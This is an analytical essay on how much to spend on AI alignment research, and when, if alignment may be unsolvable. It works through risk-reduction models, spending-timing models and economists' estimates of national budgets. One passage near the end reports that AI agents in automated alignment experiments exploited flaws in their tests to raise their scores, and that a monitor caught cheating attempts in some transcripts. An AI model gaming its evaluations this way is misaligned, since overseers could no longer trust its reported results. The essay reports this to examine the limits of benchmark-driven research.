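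Cotton-Barratt's box model gives the critics some support. In an example with invented figures, the field has already spent $1 billion, and a solution is certain to cost no more than $1 trillion. Another $8 billion would then have a 32% chance of finding it. For doubt about solvability alone to lower that chance to 2.7%, one would need a credence of about 0.92 that no solution exists in that cost range. But the box model assumes that the money turns into useful effort, which the team doubted for so large a sum, so 32% is probably too high for a single project.

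The team member conceded that a few billion dollars would probably "shake things up", and that the chance of some effect could plausibly be higher and the share of good effects smaller. If backfires remain 30% as large as successes, doubling the chance of an effect to 5.4% while lowering the share of good effects from 70% to 50% raises the expected benefit by only about 15%. These changes also make the project much less attractive to a donor who especially dislikes doing harm.

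### Why u can't be multiplied in separately

The model measures a project's effect as a proportional reduction in risk. Multiplying that proportion by the baseline risk gives the absolute reduction, so a user who enters a higher baseline gets a higher value for the same project. This is fine if research can reduce the extra risk. But if the user has raised the baseline because alignment now looks impossible, the calculation includes a reduction that research can't achieve.

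An invented example shows the size of the error. There are three possible worlds, and nobody knows which is real. A research project removes 1% of the risk in the world where alignment is hard but solvable, and does nothing in the other two.

| World | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: current methods suffice | 0.3 | 2% | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.3 | 30% | 1% |
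| Unsolvable | 0.4 | 90% | 0 |

The average risk, or overall p(doom), is 0.3 × 2% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.4 × 90% = 45.6%. The project's average proportional effect is 0.3 × 1% = 0.3%. Multiplying the two averages gives a risk reduction of 0.137 percentage points. But the project helps only in the hard world, so its expected benefit is 0.3 × 30% × 1% = 0.09 percentage points, which multiplying the averages overstates by about half.

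This happens even though the calculation has already discounted the project's effect for the chance that alignment is unsolvable. The unsolvable world contributes 36 of the 45.6 points of average risk, and the project can't remove any of them. In general, if R is the risk and e is the share of it that the project removes,

average of (R × e) = (average R × average e) + covariance of R and e

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Here it is −0.047 percentage points, because the project is useless where the risk is greatest. A model that draws R and e independently sets this term to zero.

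The next table keeps the risk in each world and the project's effect fixed, and changes only the probabilities of the worlds.

| Easy / hard / unsolvable | Overall p(doom) | Product of averages | Correct benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 19.2% | 0.058 points | 0.09 points |
| 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.4 | 45.6% | 0.137 points | 0.09 points |
| 0 / 0.3 / 0.7 | 72% | 0.216 points | 0.09 points |
| 0.45 / 0.1 / 0.45 | 44.4% | 0.044 points | 0.03 points |

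Across the top three rows, p(doom) nearly quadruples, but the value of the research does not change because the hard world is equally likely in each. The second and fourth rows have almost the same p(doom), but research is worth three times as much in the second. The product of averages equals the true benefit multiplied by the ratio of overall p(doom) to the risk in the world where research helps. In the top row that ratio is below one, so the product understates the benefit.

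The risk to use is the risk in the cases where additional research would make a difference, which is 30% in the example. The usual advice would be to use the risk conditional on alignment being solvable, not overall p(doom). This is exactly right when alignment is either unsolvable or solvable by work that still needs doing. But the example also includes an easy world, so the average risk given solvability is 16%, a mix of the easy world's 2% and the hard world's 30%. The project's average effect given solvability is 0.5%. Multiplying 0.6 × 16% × 0.5% gives 0.048 percentage points, only about half the correct answer.

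A high p(doom) is not necessarily a reason to discount research. In a comment on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, a model of how much one person's work might contribute, a reader pointed out that if disaster is likely without any effort, there is more probability for effort to shift. That is true of a dangerous problem that people have neglected. A p(doom) of 45% could reflect such a problem, or it could reflect roughly even odds that the problem is either easy or impossible.

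A user can avoid the error without rebuilding the tool. They can run it once for each world, using a baseline risk and a chance of success estimated for that world, and then average the results, weighted by their credence in each world. This takes more work, and the user must estimate how dangerous AI would be if alignment were hard but solvable, a number that people seldom publish.

### Other inputs that move with u

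Rethink Priorities warned about this kind of problem in general, writing that "unrepresented correlations may be decisive". In its example, if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread quickly to other stars, the expected value of reducing existential risk might be massively negative.

The chance of backfire could also depend on whether alignment is solvable. Alignment research might make developers overconfident, or make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development. These harms come with a benefit in the hard world but not in the unsolvable one. If the project in the example raised the risk in the unsolvable world by a relative 0.25%, from 90% to 90.225%, the expected loss would be 0.09 percentage points, which would cancel the project's whole benefit.

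This has a limit, because a risk that is already at 90% can't rise by more than 10 points. If catastrophe were certain in the unsolvable world, research could do no further damage there, and backfires would matter most in the hard world, where the outcome is still open. The direction of the correlation is therefore uncertain, but its importance is clearer. In the companion report, raising the share of bad effects from 10% to 45% halves the expected value of an otherwise identical project, from 0.016 to 0.008 percentage points per $1 billion. Clatterbuck notes that backfire matters most for projects with small expected effects, because a large reduction in risk can outweigh a fair chance of doing harm.

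The same arithmetic applies to partial solutions. The example assumes that research achieves nothing if alignment is unsolvable, but people mean different things by "unsolvable". If they mean, as Großmann does, that nobody can guarantee alignment in every situation, better training and monitoring could still prevent some disasters. Removing 0.25% of the risk in the unsolvable world would double the project's value, from 0.09 to 0.18 percentage points. By-products of research looked unimportant at moderate values of u when the unsolvable case carried no extra danger, but they matter much more when that case holds most of the risk.

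Surviving may also be worth less if alignment is unsolvable. According to the EA Forum's *Summary*, David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* argues that a high risk in every century means humanity's future is probably short, so surviving the present century gains less. In a simple model with the same risk every century, humanity can expect to survive 49 centuries if the risk is 2%, 2.3 if it is 30%, and 0.1 if it is 90%. An unsolvable alignment problem could keep the risk high, since a society that avoided building superintelligence once would have to keep avoiding it.

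One commenter argued to Rethink Priorities that an aligned superintelligence could instead lower existential risk permanently. A team member suggested representing that view by setting the risk very low after the next century. This makes sense for worlds where alignment is solvable, but applying it to every run would also assume a safe future in worlds where alignment is unsolvable, with no obvious reason for the risk to fall. The choice can greatly change the estimated value of the future. Clatterbuck reports that a future in which risk falls after a dangerous period and civilisation then expands rapidly is worth 110 million times as much as one with constant risk and no growth.

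Rethink Priorities has since modelled one link between AI risk and other estimates, in a newer model used by a fund it launched in May 2026 to divide donations among causes. If a worldview gives a near-term AI catastrophe a 20% chance, for example, the model lowers the score of every fund outside AI safety by 20%, because a catastrophe would cut short the good those funds do. This correction is reasonable, but it could mislead someone who expects a catastrophe because alignment is impossible. As u rises, malaria nets lose value and AI safety looks relatively better, even if its grants pay for research that cannot succeed. The announcement describes no matching discount for AI funds. A donor with a high u would also need to lower the estimated effect of technical research, though not necessarily that of policy work, which the AI fund also supports.

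Expectations about when advanced AI will arrive probably move with u as well, and they affect how much research anyone can finish in time.

### When researchers expect alignment to be easy

Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job, and Dalrymple, who cut his estimate of extinction risk, both came to think the easy world more likely around the start of 2026, for reasons reported in Transformer. Garriga-Alonso thinks that language models pick up a fairly good understanding of human values from their training text. He also thinks that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no new model will give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. He expects this because new models are expensive to build and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress has been smooth so far. Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he expected and is optimistic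 about using weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

In the three-world example, a person who becomes more optimistic can value research more, less or the same. Research is useful only in the hard world, so its value rises if probability moves there from the unsolvable world and falls if probability moves from the hard world to the easy one. Its value stays the same if probability moves from the unsolvable world to the easy one.

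The example's p(doom) of 45.6% happens to be close to the middle of Dalrymple's old range, 40–50%. Suppose someone starts with the example's probabilities and lowers p(doom) to 6.5%, the middle of his new range of 5–8%, without changing the risk within each world. The hard world can then have a probability of at most 0.16, so the project is worth at most 0.048 percentage points, a little over half of what it was worth before. If all the remaining risk is in the unsolvable world, the project is worth nothing. The fall in Dalrymple's estimate of overall risk therefore doesn't by itself show how much he should lower his estimate of the value of research.

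Good results from current models can lower both u and the value of research. Suppose such results had a 90% chance of appearing in the easy world and a 60% chance in each of the other two. Starting from the example's probabilities, seeing them would lower u from 0.40 to 0.35. If T, the tractability of a solvable problem, stayed fixed, research would become more valuable under the (1 − u) rule. But the results would also lower T, because they would make it more likely that the problem needs no further work. The probability of the hard world would fall from 0.30 to 0.26, and the project's value would fall from 0.09 to 0.078 percentage points.

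Several researchers doubt that the results so far favour the easy world by much. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, says the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than humans, and nobody has yet seen how current methods will cope with that. Greenblatt thinks basic methods of supervision have worked better than he expected, but he expects many things to start breaking down once models are far beyond human ability. If they are right, someone who began with a substantial credence in the hard world should keep most of it.

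Research can still be worthwhile when the risk is low. A project that removed 1% of a 5% risk would lower it by 0.05 percentage points, more than half the reduction in the original example. More alignment work is pointless only if the remaining risk would be about the same without it. Garriga-Alonso's view that current strategies will be enough comes close to implying this. Dalrymple's estimate of a 5–8% chance of extinction does not, because research could still lower that risk considerably.

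Greenblatt has published a number close to Dalrymple's, but the two measure different things. Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments were willing to coordinate internationally and the world invested heavily in safety. Dalrymple's 5–8% assumes no further progress on alignment, so on his figures all future research could remove at most 8 percentage points of risk. Greenblatt's 7% is the risk that would remain after a great deal of successful effort, some of it research. Treating each number as a general p(doom) and multiplying it by a project's effect would give nearly the same result, even though research could reduce much more risk on Greenblatt's view.

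## A model of when to spend on AI safety if the problem may be hard

A funder who has put a value on research still has to decide when to pay for it. Money that stays invested grows, but research that starts too late may produce nothing before advanced AI arrives. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model that finds the best schedule for a given view of how hard the problem is and how soon AGI will come. Unlike those two factors, a chance that alignment is unsolvable lowers the value of every schedule without changing which one is best.

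### Money, research and influence

The model has a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk, which Cook and Corlouer took to be about $4 billion. Each year the funder chooses how much to spend on research and how much on influence. Research includes safety knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence means control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or through policy. All three are stocks that build up or run down over time. With Cook's guesses for the inputs, two of the equations are roughly

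yearly change in money = rM − x − y

yearly change in research = x^0.3 − 0.03R

Here M is the money left, r its growth rate, R the stock of research, and x and y the year's spending on research and influence. The 0.03 means research loses 3% of its value a year as it goes out of date. The exponent 0.3 gives strongly diminishing returns, since doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Spending $100 million in each of ten years therefore produces about five times as much new research as spending $1 billion in one. Influence has a similar equation, but its returns diminish faster, half of it is gone in 2.8 years, and it becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

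Research and influence combine into one number, preparedness (S). If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. The model weights each year's chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives in that year and discounts it by 2% a year for the risk of other catastrophes. The best spending schedule is the one with the highest total.

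Cook and Corlouer chose three settings for difficulty. The last two columns of the table follow from their formula.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Steepness l | Gain from the next unit of preparedness | Units needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 3.9 points | 5.5 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 0.9 points | 22 |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 0.2 points | 64 |

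The curve makes small efforts look less valuable than the box model does. In the box model, every tenfold increase in total effort adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success. In one of Cook and Corlouer's tests, raising the starting fund from 1% to 10% of its actual size added 5 points to the discounted chance of success, while raising it from 10% to 100% added 23.

### Why timing matters less on a hard problem

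Cook and Corlouer compared the best schedule with a constant one that spends 2% of the fund on research and 2% on influence every year. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% in total at the time. The table shows how much the best schedule improves the chance of success, for three median dates of AGI's arrival.

| Median date of AGI | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
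| 2030 | 37.6% | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| 2040 | 18.4% | 14.9% | 5.85% |
| 2050 | 11.8% | 12.0% | 1.55% |

These are relative improvements in the chance of success, not percentage points. If the constant schedule gave a 5% chance of solving a hard problem, a 12.3% improvement would raise it to only 5.6%.

The gains in the last column are small because a hard problem lies on the flat left-hand end of the curve, where the somewhat greater preparedness from better timing barely changes the outcome. Each unit of preparedness also adds about the same amount whenever it comes, so the funder has no reason to hurry towards a steep section it will never reach. With diminishing returns, the best plan is then to spread spending fairly evenly, which the constant schedule already does. Medium problems gain slightly more than easy ones in two of the three rows, probably because an easy problem has a good chance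 of going well even on a poor schedule.

The timing of spending matters more when timelines are short, however hard the problem is. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the fund was growing by 20% a year, so a funder who spent 4% a year would have more money in 2030 than in 2022. In their model, money left over when AGI arrives has no value. With a median AGI arrival date of 2030, the best spending rate for the rest of the decade was about 25% of the fund a year on an easy problem and 35% on a hard one. With a 2050 median, the best rate was higher on an easy problem, at about 15% a year, than on a hard one, at between 5% and 9%.

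All of these gains assume that the funder knows how hard the problem is and roughly when AGI will come. In a later test, Cook made nearly all the inputs uncertain, and the best constant rate was then 4–6% a year. The schedule that looks poor in the table's first row is therefore close to the best simple rule for a funder who doesn't know the problem's difficulty or when AGI will come.

### If the problem may be unsolvable

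If no amount of preparedness helps, the success curve is flat at zero. Every spending schedule then gives the same result, so the model gives no reason to choose one over another.

Few people are certain of that. Cook and Corlouer distinguish much the same three worlds as the earlier example (easy, hard but solvable, and unsolvable), and tell users who are unsure which they are in to enter their inputs as if they were sure the problem is hard but solvable, since that is the world where effort matters. Allowing for the other two worlds adds a fixed amount to the chance of success or scales it down, and neither change affects which schedule is best. Someone with a u of 0.9 should therefore follow the same schedule as someone with a u of 0, although the benefit in percentage points is a tenth as large.

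Choosing the "hard" setting is therefore the wrong way to represent doubt about solvability. Suppose two people both think that AGI arriving now would have a 4% chance of going well, and both have a median date for AGI that is 18 years away, as 2040 was in 2022. The first thinks the problem is solvable but hard, so under the model they should spend 6–8% of the fund a year. The second thinks there is a 60% chance that the problem is unsolvable (u = 0.6) and that it is of medium difficulty otherwise, which also gives 0.4 × 10% = 4%. The second person should spend about 12% a year.

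This result depends on the money having no other use. *The optimal timing* leaves out other causes, and so does a similar model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, in which donors want to fund only AI safety research until AGI arrives. A funder with a high u might prefer to fund another cause. The result also requires u to stay fixed. Someone who expected to learn in five years whether alignment is solvable would have a reason to save money until then. Influence in the model also can't delay AGI, so the model leaves out the shift from research towards governance that a high u may justify.

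### How timelines and difficulty interact

If AGI comes sooner, the field has less time to find a solution, but the date doesn't affect whether one exists. Extending the box model can separate these two factors. This example uses invented figures. As in the earlier example, alignment is 80% likely to be solvable and could need up to 1,000 times the effort so far. It also assumes that the field's total effort grows by 30% a year.

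| Years until AGI | Total effort by then, as a multiple of effort so far | Solved in time | Solvable but not solved in time | Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 12% | 68% | 20% |
| 14 | 39 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 24 | 543 | 73% | 7% | 20% |

Someone who becomes more pessimistic because AGI now looks closer should move probability between the third and fourth columns and leave u unchanged. That kind of pessimism can make research more valuable, because an extra unit of effort adds proportionally more when the total is small. The extra unit raises the chance of success about 14 times as much if AGI is 4 years away as if it is 14 years away.

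Cotton-Barratt made this the basis of an argument for working on early-arrival scenarios even if they are unlikely. His 2015 report compares AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away ("later"). Many people will have the chance to work on the later problem, but only those working now can do anything about the early one. In his model of direct effects,

value of work on soon / value of work on later = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total effort on later / total effort on soon)

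Relevance reflects that people can see more clearly what would help in the near future. He collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were that "soon" was 0.22 times as likely as "later", that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to "soon", and that the later problem would eventually receive 10 times as much effort. Multiplying these makes work on the early scenario about three times as valuable as work on the later one. A second model assumes that work today attracts more work in the future, which favours problems that leave more time for that growth. In this model, work on the later problem was about 1.5 times as valuable.

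The probabilities he used are now out of date. Someone who now thinks the two periods are equally likely, and keeps the other medians, would find early work 15 times as valuable for its direct effect and 3 times as valuable for growth, so both models would favor early work. But the inputs are very uncertain, and his colleagues' estimates of relative effort alone ranged from 1.4 to 30. Doubt about solvability doesn't affect the comparison, because it multiplies the value of early and late work by the same factor, (1 − u).

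The argument depends on logarithmic returns, under which the first units of effort are worth the most. On an S-shaped curve they may be worth very little, and a person could reasonably give up on scenarios where AGI comes early and save for those where it comes later. Cook and Corlouer found that this was only occasionally the best plan. In one such case, the median date for AGI was 2030, but the chance of success was only 0.1% if AGI came immediately. Saving was best there because a few decades of work could reach the steep part of the curve if AGI came late.

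Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives a different reason for caution. If AI companies fully automate their own research by the end of 2027, funders will struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars, because it takes time to build organisations and train researchers. The note concludes that people who can work on the risk of AI takeover right away have the most effect if automation is closer to two years away, and that money has the most effect if it is closer to ten. One of its arguments for later scenarios is that funders may have more time to hire AI systems as researchers.

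### What AI labour does to the 2022 inputs

Many of the inputs to Cook and Corlouer's model were soon out of date. They took their AGI dates partly from a forecasting site whose median was then 2040. More than half of the wealth they counted for the wider effective altruism movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt the following month. They also assumed that AI progress and safety research don't affect each other, though they did not expect this simplification to matter much.

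The timing of spending on AI safety matters a great deal in 2026. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers on one benchmark in 2024 and had essentially mastered the benchmark within fifteen months.

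Some of this labour goes into alignment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for humans supervising something smarter than themselves. Each method's score was how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days. Nine copies of Claude then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. In a later Anthropic study, Claude found training methods that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score. Experienced researchers closed 20%, but they had no chance to revise their methods after seeing results.

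Cheap AI labour would make the model's returns to spending diminish more slowly. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times the money buys only twice as much research, partly because good researchers are scarce. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the first experiment, reports that its team had far more promising directions than people to pursue them. But Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for. That would push the exponent towards 1, and weaker diminishing returns favoured faster spending in Cook and Corlouer's tests. A funder who expects AI systems to be much better at research next year might still prefer to wait.

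In the box model, AI labour moves the field quickly along the logarithmic scale. If AGI is four years away and AI labour multiplies total effort by a further ten, the chance of solving alignment in time rises from the table's 12% to 39%, and the chance that a solution exists but comes too late falls from 68% to 41%. The chance that no solution exists stays at 20%. Even unlimited labour could not raise the chance of success above 80%, so the forecast depends more on u as labour increases.

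The same labour also speeds up AI development. If it brought AGI forward from 14 years away to 4, it would have to multiply the field's total effort by about 14 just to make up for the lost decade of growth. More hours of AI work also may not produce proportionally more progress. Anthropic chose the supervision problem because it has a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. The best method found for it gave no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on a production model. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck could move from producing ideas to checking them. If nobody knows how to score the hard part of alignment, multiplying the work on problems that can be scored may bring the field little closer to a solution.

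Benchmark results could also keep improving even if alignment is impossible. Agents in the supervision experiment sometimes raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the tests, and a monitor in the later study found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic disqualified the exploits it caught in the first experiment, but a field that relies on such scores could take a long time to notice it was failing.

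## An economist's estimate of national spending when part of the risk cannot be removed

The funders in the earlier models have billions of dollars at most. A national government could spend far more, which raises the question of how much consumption a country should give up. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates this with the methods governments use for other threats to life. His benchmark is the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His model is well suited to studying unsolvability because one of its inputs is the share of the risk that no amount of money can remove.

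### Consumption now against survival later

In the model, a typical person divides a fixed income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. After T years AI either causes extinction or doesn't. The person chooses x to maximise

U(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here U(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, β discounts the future, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction:

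δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0 × e^(−αNx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ0. Unlimited spending would lower it to (1 − φ)δ0, so φ is the removable share. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α determines how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones sets α using ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
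|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending, δ0 | 1% | 0–2% |
| Removable share, φ | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| Share of removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates, ξ | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |

The estimate uses US agencies' value of a life, about $10 million, or 180 times the average American's yearly consumption. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left when the risk arrives, so with discounting the value falls to about 122 times yearly consumption. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

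Spending is optimal when the last dollar reduces risk by just enough to justify the lost consumption. With the baseline inputs, Jones estimates the optimum at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

### The removable share as a credence

Jones defines φ as a share of the risk and does not discuss whether alignment has a solution. But an all-or-nothing chance of unsolvability leads to the same formula. Suppose that with probability u alignment is unsolvable and the risk stays at δ0 whatever anyone spends. Otherwise enough money could remove all of it. The expected risk is

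u × δ0 + (1 − u) × δ0 × e^(−αNx)

which is Jones's equation with φ = 1 − u. The person in his model cares only about the expected risk. A 50% chance that none of the risk is removable therefore justifies the same budget as certainty that exactly half of it is.

The best budget depends on φ and δ0 only through their product, so his published results for double and half the baseline risk also apply to u = 0 and u = 0.75, respectively. The last row of the table comes from solving his equation.

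| u | φ | Best budget, % of GDP a year | Budget if it fell in proportion to 1 − u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.8 | 11.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.3 |

The equivalence assumes that money could remove the whole risk if alignment is solvable. That may be too optimistic, since Jones's risk includes "bad actors" who use AI to design a lethal virus, and an aligned AI might not stop them. If solving alignment would remove only part of the risk, φ is (1 − u) times that share. His baseline of 0.5 could describe someone with a u of 0.3 who thinks a solution would remove 71% of the risk. For that person, discounting the 0.5 again for unsolvability would count the same doubt twice.

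Safety spending in the model also covers more than alignment research. In slides from August 2025, Jones suggests slowing down and focusing on narrow AI as possible ways to reduce the risk. Someone with a u of 0.9 who thought a government could pay for an effective halt might put φ close to 1. The table applies to that person only if the money goes to technical research.

### Why the budget falls slowly and then stops

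The value of the first dollar follows the (1 − u) rule because it is proportional to φ. The best budget doesn't scale in proportion to φ, because each year's worth of GDP spent halves the remaining removable risk. Doubling the removable risk therefore justifies only about one more halving, which takes much less than double the spending.

One round costs a year's GDP, or 10% of GDP a year over the decade. Each time φ halves, the best budget falls by a little less than that, about 7.5 percentage points, because people value consumption more as they give more of it up. The budget is 23.2% of GDP when φ is 1, 15.8% at 0.5, 8.3% at 0.25 and 0.6% at 0.125, so each halving removes a larger share of what remains.

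In Jones's model, the first dollar has a limited return, and if that return is too low, the best budget is zero. But Cotton-Barratt assumed logarithmic returns, so his ideal total falls in proportion to the chance of a solution and reaches zero only when that chance is zero.

The cut-off follows from three numbers. With ξ at 0.5 and T at 10, αN is −10 × ln(0.5), or 6.93. The removable risk is 0.01 × φ, and the discounted value of life is 122 years of consumption. Multiplying them gives the benefit of the first dollar relative to its cost:

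6.93 × 0.01φ × 122 = 8.46φ

Spending is worthwhile only if this exceeds 1, which requires φ above about 0.12 and u below 0.88. Jones also gives an approximation that replaces 6.93 with ξT, which is 5, and rounds the value of life to 120. That puts the cut-off at φ = 0.17, or u = 0.83. At u = 0.85, optimal spending is zero under the approximation but 2.7% of GDP under the exact equation.

Either way, the budget is very sensitive to u near the cut-off. Someone unsure whether their credence is 0.8 or 0.9 can't use this model to decide whether the country should spend 6% of GDP or nothing.

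### What 15.8% of GDP would buy

The sizes of these budgets are harder to defend than the pattern. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. In return, each person's risk of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The country would be paying roughly $40 million for each life it expected to save, four times the value Jones started with.

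The mismatch seems to come from the length of the period. The equation includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending, but U(c) enters only once, so it includes only one year of lost consumption. Including all ten years lowers the first dollar's relative benefit from 8.46φ to 0.85φ, which is below 1 for every possible φ. On the baseline inputs, the best budget would then be zero even if alignment were certainly solvable.

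The pattern in the table still holds after this correction. A tenfold higher risk would offset the tenfold higher cost, so the table's budgets are right for someone who puts the baseline risk at 10% instead of 1%. An estimate of 10% is not extreme. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At 5%, the best budget in the corrected model is still 8.3% of GDP if u is 0.5, and zero if u is above about 0.76. In general, spending passes the test only if the removable part of the risk is more than about 1.2%.

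### Ten million simulations

Jones knew his inputs were guesses, so he also solved the model ten million times, drawing each input uniformly at random from its range in the first table.

| | Main simulation | Counting one future generation | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best budget | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Draws in which the best budget is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
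| Draws in which it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

In each draw, the model finds the best budget for someone who knows all the inputs exactly, and the 8.1% is the average of those budgets. It is therefore not advice for a government that doesn't know φ, which has to choose one budget without knowing which draw it is in.

Suppose φ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with the other inputs at baseline. Someone who knew φ would spend nothing if it were 0 and 23.2% of GDP if it were 1, an average of 11.6%. Someone who had to commit before finding out should spend 15.8%, the budget for φ = 0.5. If every value of φ from 0 to 1 were equally likely instead, the separate budgets would average about 13.7%, and the best single budget would still be 15.8%.

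If φ is independent of the other inputs, the expected risk depends only on the average φ. A person who can't decide whether u should be 0.3 or 0.7 can therefore use 0.5 and lose nothing, unless they could learn more before choosing.

The 33.1% is the share of input combinations in which spending is not worth its cost. Many of those combine a small risk with ineffective spending. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes them as cases where the risk is negligible or the effort would not work. The 33.1% is therefore weak evidence of how likely alignment is to be unsolvable. In the simulations, φ averages 0.5 and only a tenth of the draws correspond to a u above 0.9, so the 8.1% is not a suitable estimate for someone who is nearly sure that alignment is impossible.

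If the model counted every year of lost consumption, optimal spending would be zero in most of the draws, because the removable risk averages only 0.5%. The results of the higher-risk simulation would change less.

Jones has not changed the main results since the March 2025 working paper. His slides from that August repeat the baseline inputs and simulation results but end with a much smaller figure, as he calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, about $100 billion a year. The abstract of his book chapter extends the period of danger from the next decade to the next "decade or two" and keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

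### The price of certain safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026) give an even larger estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare a future with risky AI to one in which AI is certain to be safe but everyone gives up a fixed share of consumption every year, forever. The share that makes the two futures equally good is the most society should be willing to pay for that safety.

In the low-risk case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction immediately. If it doesn't, there is another 1% chance that people will be unable to correct its goals later, leading to extinction after 50 years. Society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption to avoid this. The share depends on how fast AI makes the economy grow and how much people discount the future. It is 12% in the least favourable combination considered and 25% with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. With the same growth and discount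 rates, the share for a 10% risk of immediate extinction is 87.5%.

Growiec and Prettner assume that the payment removes the risk with certainty, so these shares measure the value of safety and, unlike Jones's budgets, don't account for whether money can buy it. Extending their model to a payment that works only if alignment is solvable lowers the 25% to about 13% at u = 0.5 and about 3% at u = 0.9. The share stays above zero until u reaches 1, because even a small chance of safety is worth something. Jones's budget can reach zero because he also considers how much safety each dollar buys.

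Jones assumes that AI will be built, whereas Growiec and Prettner find that, with a realistic aversion to risk, society should develop it only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If the baseline risk is 1%, unlimited safety spending still leaves an expected risk of u × 1%. A u above 0.28 would then be a reason not to build the AI at all, even though a u of 0.28 is far too low to stop research spending in Jones's published model.

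That conclusion depends on what AI would do for people who survive. In earlier work that Jones summarises in his slides, even very cautious people would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI also halved death rates from other causes, because they will die of something anyway.

### Where the inputs come from

No evidence supports the baseline φ of 0.5, the even spread from 0 to 1, or the values used for ξ. A commenter on the EA Forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* asked how much risk reduction Jones had assumed per dollar, and worried that $100 billion a year, badly spent, could leave the world worse off than spending nothing. Jones's equation does not allow for that, because spending in it can never raise the risk. The economist Li Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research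 removes.

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised related doubts in his slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2023; the date is two years before the paper's, presumably by mistake). He points out that the deaths and the costs were both well defined during the pandemic, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. He also notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development itself.

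Joshua Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, goes further, arguing that the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI down dramatically. If so, the main cost is lost growth. Jones's model leaves out that cost because safety spending in the model has no effect on future income.

Lashkari also asks what would happen if a government prepared for the worst plausible probability of catastrophe instead of the average. Doing this for δ0 raises the budget, because the worst case is a high risk. But if φ might be zero, the worst case for φ is that spending achieves nothing, and a government that plans only for that case should spend nothing on research, however small u is.

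Gan's model has the same difficulty. A regulator promises to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. In Gan's main scenario, the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as his central estimate. A regulator who can't rule out that research is useless therefore can't guarantee both. Averaging over the possibilities, as Jones's model does, still allows the regulator to choose a policy, but without a guarantee.

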